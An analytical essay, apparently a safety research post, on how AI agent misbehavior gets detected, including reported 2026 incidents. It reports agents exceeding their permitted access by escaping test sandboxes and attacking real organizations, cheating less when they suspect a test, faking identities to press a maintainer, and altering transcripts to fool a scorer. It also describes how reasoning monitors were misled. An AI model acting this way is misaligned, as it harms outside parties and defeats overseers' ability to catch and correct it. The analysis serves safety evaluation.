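Researchers set the agent's goal in both experiments. AISI had models try to escape, while Siren's agents were at most trying to finish a routine job. An agent told to escape now can't wait for an easier sandbox, as a schemer could. It has to attempt difficult escapes that a schemer would avoid, which might be why the monitor had so many complex escapes to catch.

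The share of attacks that a monitor catches also depends on how testers generate them. AISI found that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful staged attacks, depending on the method.

Tests that tempt agents to misbehave raise a different problem, since the misbehavior may be too mild to reveal how the agents would act for higher stakes. In Siren's misuse cases, an agent cuts a corner to complete its assigned work. An agent that takes a password someone left behind to meet a deadline may have no interest in doing anything worse, and a model that never cuts corners could still have an unrelated aim that the scenarios give it no chance to pursue.

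### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often think about evaluations. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic investigated whether such a suspicion affected what the model did. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each test record from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the suspicion was connected to a concrete choice.

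Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of the records, and three other recent Claude models reached it in between 32% and 36% (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often the suspicion mattered but gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behavior. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down, or by how much.

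peralice's experiment gives an estimate for one task. Adding a single line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line had hardly any effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Only days earlier, peralice had written about this kind of adjustment as something that current models did not do.

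Even the 34% may underestimate how often the model cheats when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in half of the runs without the added line, and cheated in 7% of those. It would then have cheated in 61% of the others. The one-half is a made-up figure for illustration, and an explicit statement may affect a model more than its own guess does. But a tester who sees only the average can't distinguish a model that cheats moderately often from one that cheats a lot when it thinks it isn't being watched.

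The same doubt applies to the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in Siren. Anthropic thinks that training on examples and practice tasks with clear limits may explain part of it, but 杨 reports that the company has not fully determined the cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after AISI investigated how Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of its tests, AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations were better training and greater awareness of being tested.

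Siren's most effective measure was a prompt that names the sandbox and lists six rules about leaving it. The prompt tells the agent what its developers care about, but it may also make the agent suspect that it is being tested on those rules. Some of the 68% to 96% reduction could come from that suspicion, in which case the rules might work less well in a product where similar text appears in every session and the agent has learned to treat it as routine.

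Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may conclude that nobody can get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, but on grounds that did not support the conclusion. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, but the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

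The model's stated belief about whether it was in a simulation changed with the question, while its behavior stayed the same. This makes it hard to excuse the behavior, even partly, on the grounds that the model honestly believed it was in a simulation. The findings are also a problem for monitors that read reasoning, which may let an attack pass because the text contains a plausible explanation for it, even if that explanation had no real influence on what the model did.

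Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. Good behavior deserves less weight. By that standard, AISI's 45% is stronger evidence than Siren's low rates. If a model hid its abilities during AISI's test, the true figure would be higher than 45%, but if a model behaved well in Siren because it recognized the bait, Siren's low rates would understate misuse.

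## What the incidents of 2026 show about which layer noticed

In July 2026, OpenAI, UK AISI and Anthropic each discovered that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real organizations. In such a test, an agent typically has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure what the models could do, the testers had switched off the filters that normally stop people from using them for hacking, so the agents faced fewer layers of defense than a customer's agent would. But unlike the agents in Siren, these agents reached real networks, so records of the incidents show which of the remaining layers raised an alarm and how long that took.

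### Two early alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its test in sandboxes without direct internet access, where agents could install software only through an internal package server. It also had controls on outgoing traffic, a security monitoring tool and staff on call. According to the technical report it published afterwards, OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning, because it had concentrated such monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents.

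In May, two months before the attack, agents started leaving each other messages on the package server, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. An internal team saw some of these messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the server. The monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server, and responders who investigated the outage found the administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the routes it knew about, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

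Agents reached the internet again on July 8 through a different flaw in the rebuilt server, less than two days after it came online. They soon found a different way to leave messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered actions in the campaign over roughly four and a half days, or nearly three a minute.

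Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security data, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

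OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in began. It concerned agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, activity that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies realized they might be investigating the same incident.

Responders began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

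The server rebuild is the closest these incidents come to a natural test of displacement. OpenAI blocked one route, and agents found another. Before the rebuild, an alert came the day after agents took control of the server. Afterwards, agents had internet access for more than 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them. The agents seem to have moved to a method that was harder to detect.

However, the old route had not been easy to detect either. Agents had used it to reach the internet in May, and an outage, rather than a safeguard, exposed the full extent of their access in July. The agents in the later runs also did not need to compare a noisy method with a quiet one. The rebuilt server rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses, and agents kept looking until something worked. The case shows how quickly many persistent agents can get around a repair, but it is weak evidence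 about whether the repair made them harder to notice.

OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff had let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, a rule that might have helped as much as a better monitor.

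### A detour that set off an alarm at AISI

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, and the agents did not try to break out of it. But AISI had no monitor watching the test as it ran, and the instructions did not forbid the agents to approach people online.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

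The institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network on the morning of July 28, up to three days after the activity began on July 25. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

The agent had turned to the anonymity network because of restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the software project. Someone else's layer of defense had pushed the agent onto a more conspicuous route than its original one, which is what advocates of layered defenses hope for. This is the clearest real example of that effect in an AI agent, but it depended on luck. AISI happened to monitor the kind of traffic that the detour produced, while the agent's messages to real people had set off no alarm. If there had been another way around GitHub's restrictions,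 the agent might have taken a route that AISI did not monitor.

People outside UK AISI prevented the worst outcome. A human maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

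### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic found three incidents by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, without having received an alarm. It began the search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and by the next day had found all three, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed.

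The layer that should have contained these agents was missing. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew this. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic thinks that checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

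One outside layer did work quickly. When Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software, the registry's automated security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The removal limited the damage, but Anthropic did not learn of the attack until it searched its transcripts.

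That search missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real organizations in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, a first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

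Such searches are difficult because serious incidents are rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand would produce about 140 false alarms along with the six real cases. Testing whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet is much easier, and doesn't require anyone to judge what an agent intended.

The four incidents involved four different models, but all took place in tests that Irregular had built. This is the kind of correlated failure described earlier. Anthropic could not have fixed the problem by replacing one model with another, because the models all ran in the same faulty containment.

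### Evidence left and attacks caught in time

An attack leaves evidence if someone reading the records later could recognize it. To catch an attack in time, defenders must recognize and stop it before it does the harm they are trying to prevent. All of these incidents left ample evidence, but finding them took days to months.

| Incident | Recorded activity | What led to its discovery | Time from first known attack |
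|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's discovery of the intrusion | About 17,600 actions | Automated analysis of security data | At most about 5 days |
| OpenAI's discovery of the same intrusion | About 700 agents | An alert about a different attack | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the connection |
| AISI | 19 actions in 10 runs | General security monitoring | Up to 3 days |
| Anthropic, first three | 6 runs | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months for the earliest |
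| Anthropic, January | 1 run | Gathering transcripts for METR | About 7 months |

A company can log every attack and still catch few of them in time, because each step between the record and the response can fail. Suppose alerts pick out 80% of the logged attacks and staff take half of those alerts seriously. If a quarter of the resulting responses come before the damage is done, the company catches 10% of attacks in time. OpenAI's June alert reached people who understood where the activity came from but did not stop it. In Anthropic's tests, the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had examined for this purpose.

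Because AI agents work quickly, delays in detection do more harm. Each of Anthropic's seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Mandiant's figures for human intruders imply a 5% chance of discovery each day. At that rate, defenders would notice a 34-hour attack before it ended only about 7% of the time.

The exposure formula works best for a monitor that checks every action as it happens, since an agent that acts three times a minute gives the monitor thousands of chances to notice. A person who reads the logs once a week doesn't get this benefit, because the whole attack may happen between two readings. Forcing an agent to take more steps therefore helps much more when a monitor can interrupt the agent than when the extra steps only make the transcript longer.

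Late discovery still has some value. Anthropic could warn the organizations it had harmed, and AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. Both could also study the models' behavior and change their tests. Anthropic found the January attack only because it had kept the transcript. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days and would have had no transcript to search.

Anthropic later tested whether its current monitors would have caught its first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught them reliably. The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and a separate safeguard for its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated,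 a weakness that Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about.

These results are encouraging for live monitoring, but like OpenAI's estimate, they come from a developer that already knew what to look for.

### Agents pursuing a task, not a hidden aim

The agents were mostly reckless rather than scheming. In its own incidents, Anthropic found that the models kept pursuing their task even when doing so could cause harm, and that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents, and no attempt to conceal what they had done. One model stopped its attack when it realized the target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the episode.

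Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. The company now takes the models' part in the incidents more seriously, but it still doesn't think the models were scheming.

AISI likewise attributes the deception in its incident to persistent pursuit of a difficult task. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty instruction does not fully explain the behavior.

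Outside Anthropic's four cases, the agent in AISI's test did conceal some of its activity. When someone publicly challenged its malicious code, it edited its earlier activity on GitHub to look harmless. Anthropic called the agent's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). But the agent was deceiving strangers, and AISI could still read its records.

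At OpenAI, METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. It also says there was little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers.

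The 7% is also approximate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Still, the finding means that the incident can't be treated as free of concealment. The agents in the incident were willing to mislead a system they thought would judge them, as a monitor does.

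The investigators found no model that was hiding a lasting aim from its developer. Such a model would have had little reason to overload a server or send tens of thousands of messages. Under the same monitoring, finding it would probably have taken longer than finding these agents did. It might also have done less damage while it stayed quiet, so these delays don't measure how much harm a careful model could cause undetected.

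### Incidents that nobody found

The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't show what share of incidents defenders discover. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A common log that recorded how people discovered each incident would better show which layers detect incidents, but it would still omit those that no layer detected.

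Searches of old records can reduce this gap. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, with close to four million messages, for similar behavior. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is fairly reassuring about other attacks over the internet. But because it started by looking for signs of internet access, it could easily have missed an agent that quietly did poor safety research inside the company.

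More cases have appeared since July. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists an August report of a similar incident at Meta. In the institute's simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. These simulations help estimate how often a model will attack, but not how quickly a real organization would notice.

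The rise in known incidents is also a poor guide to how fast incidents are becoming more common. Anthropic's took place between January and July, but the company found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.
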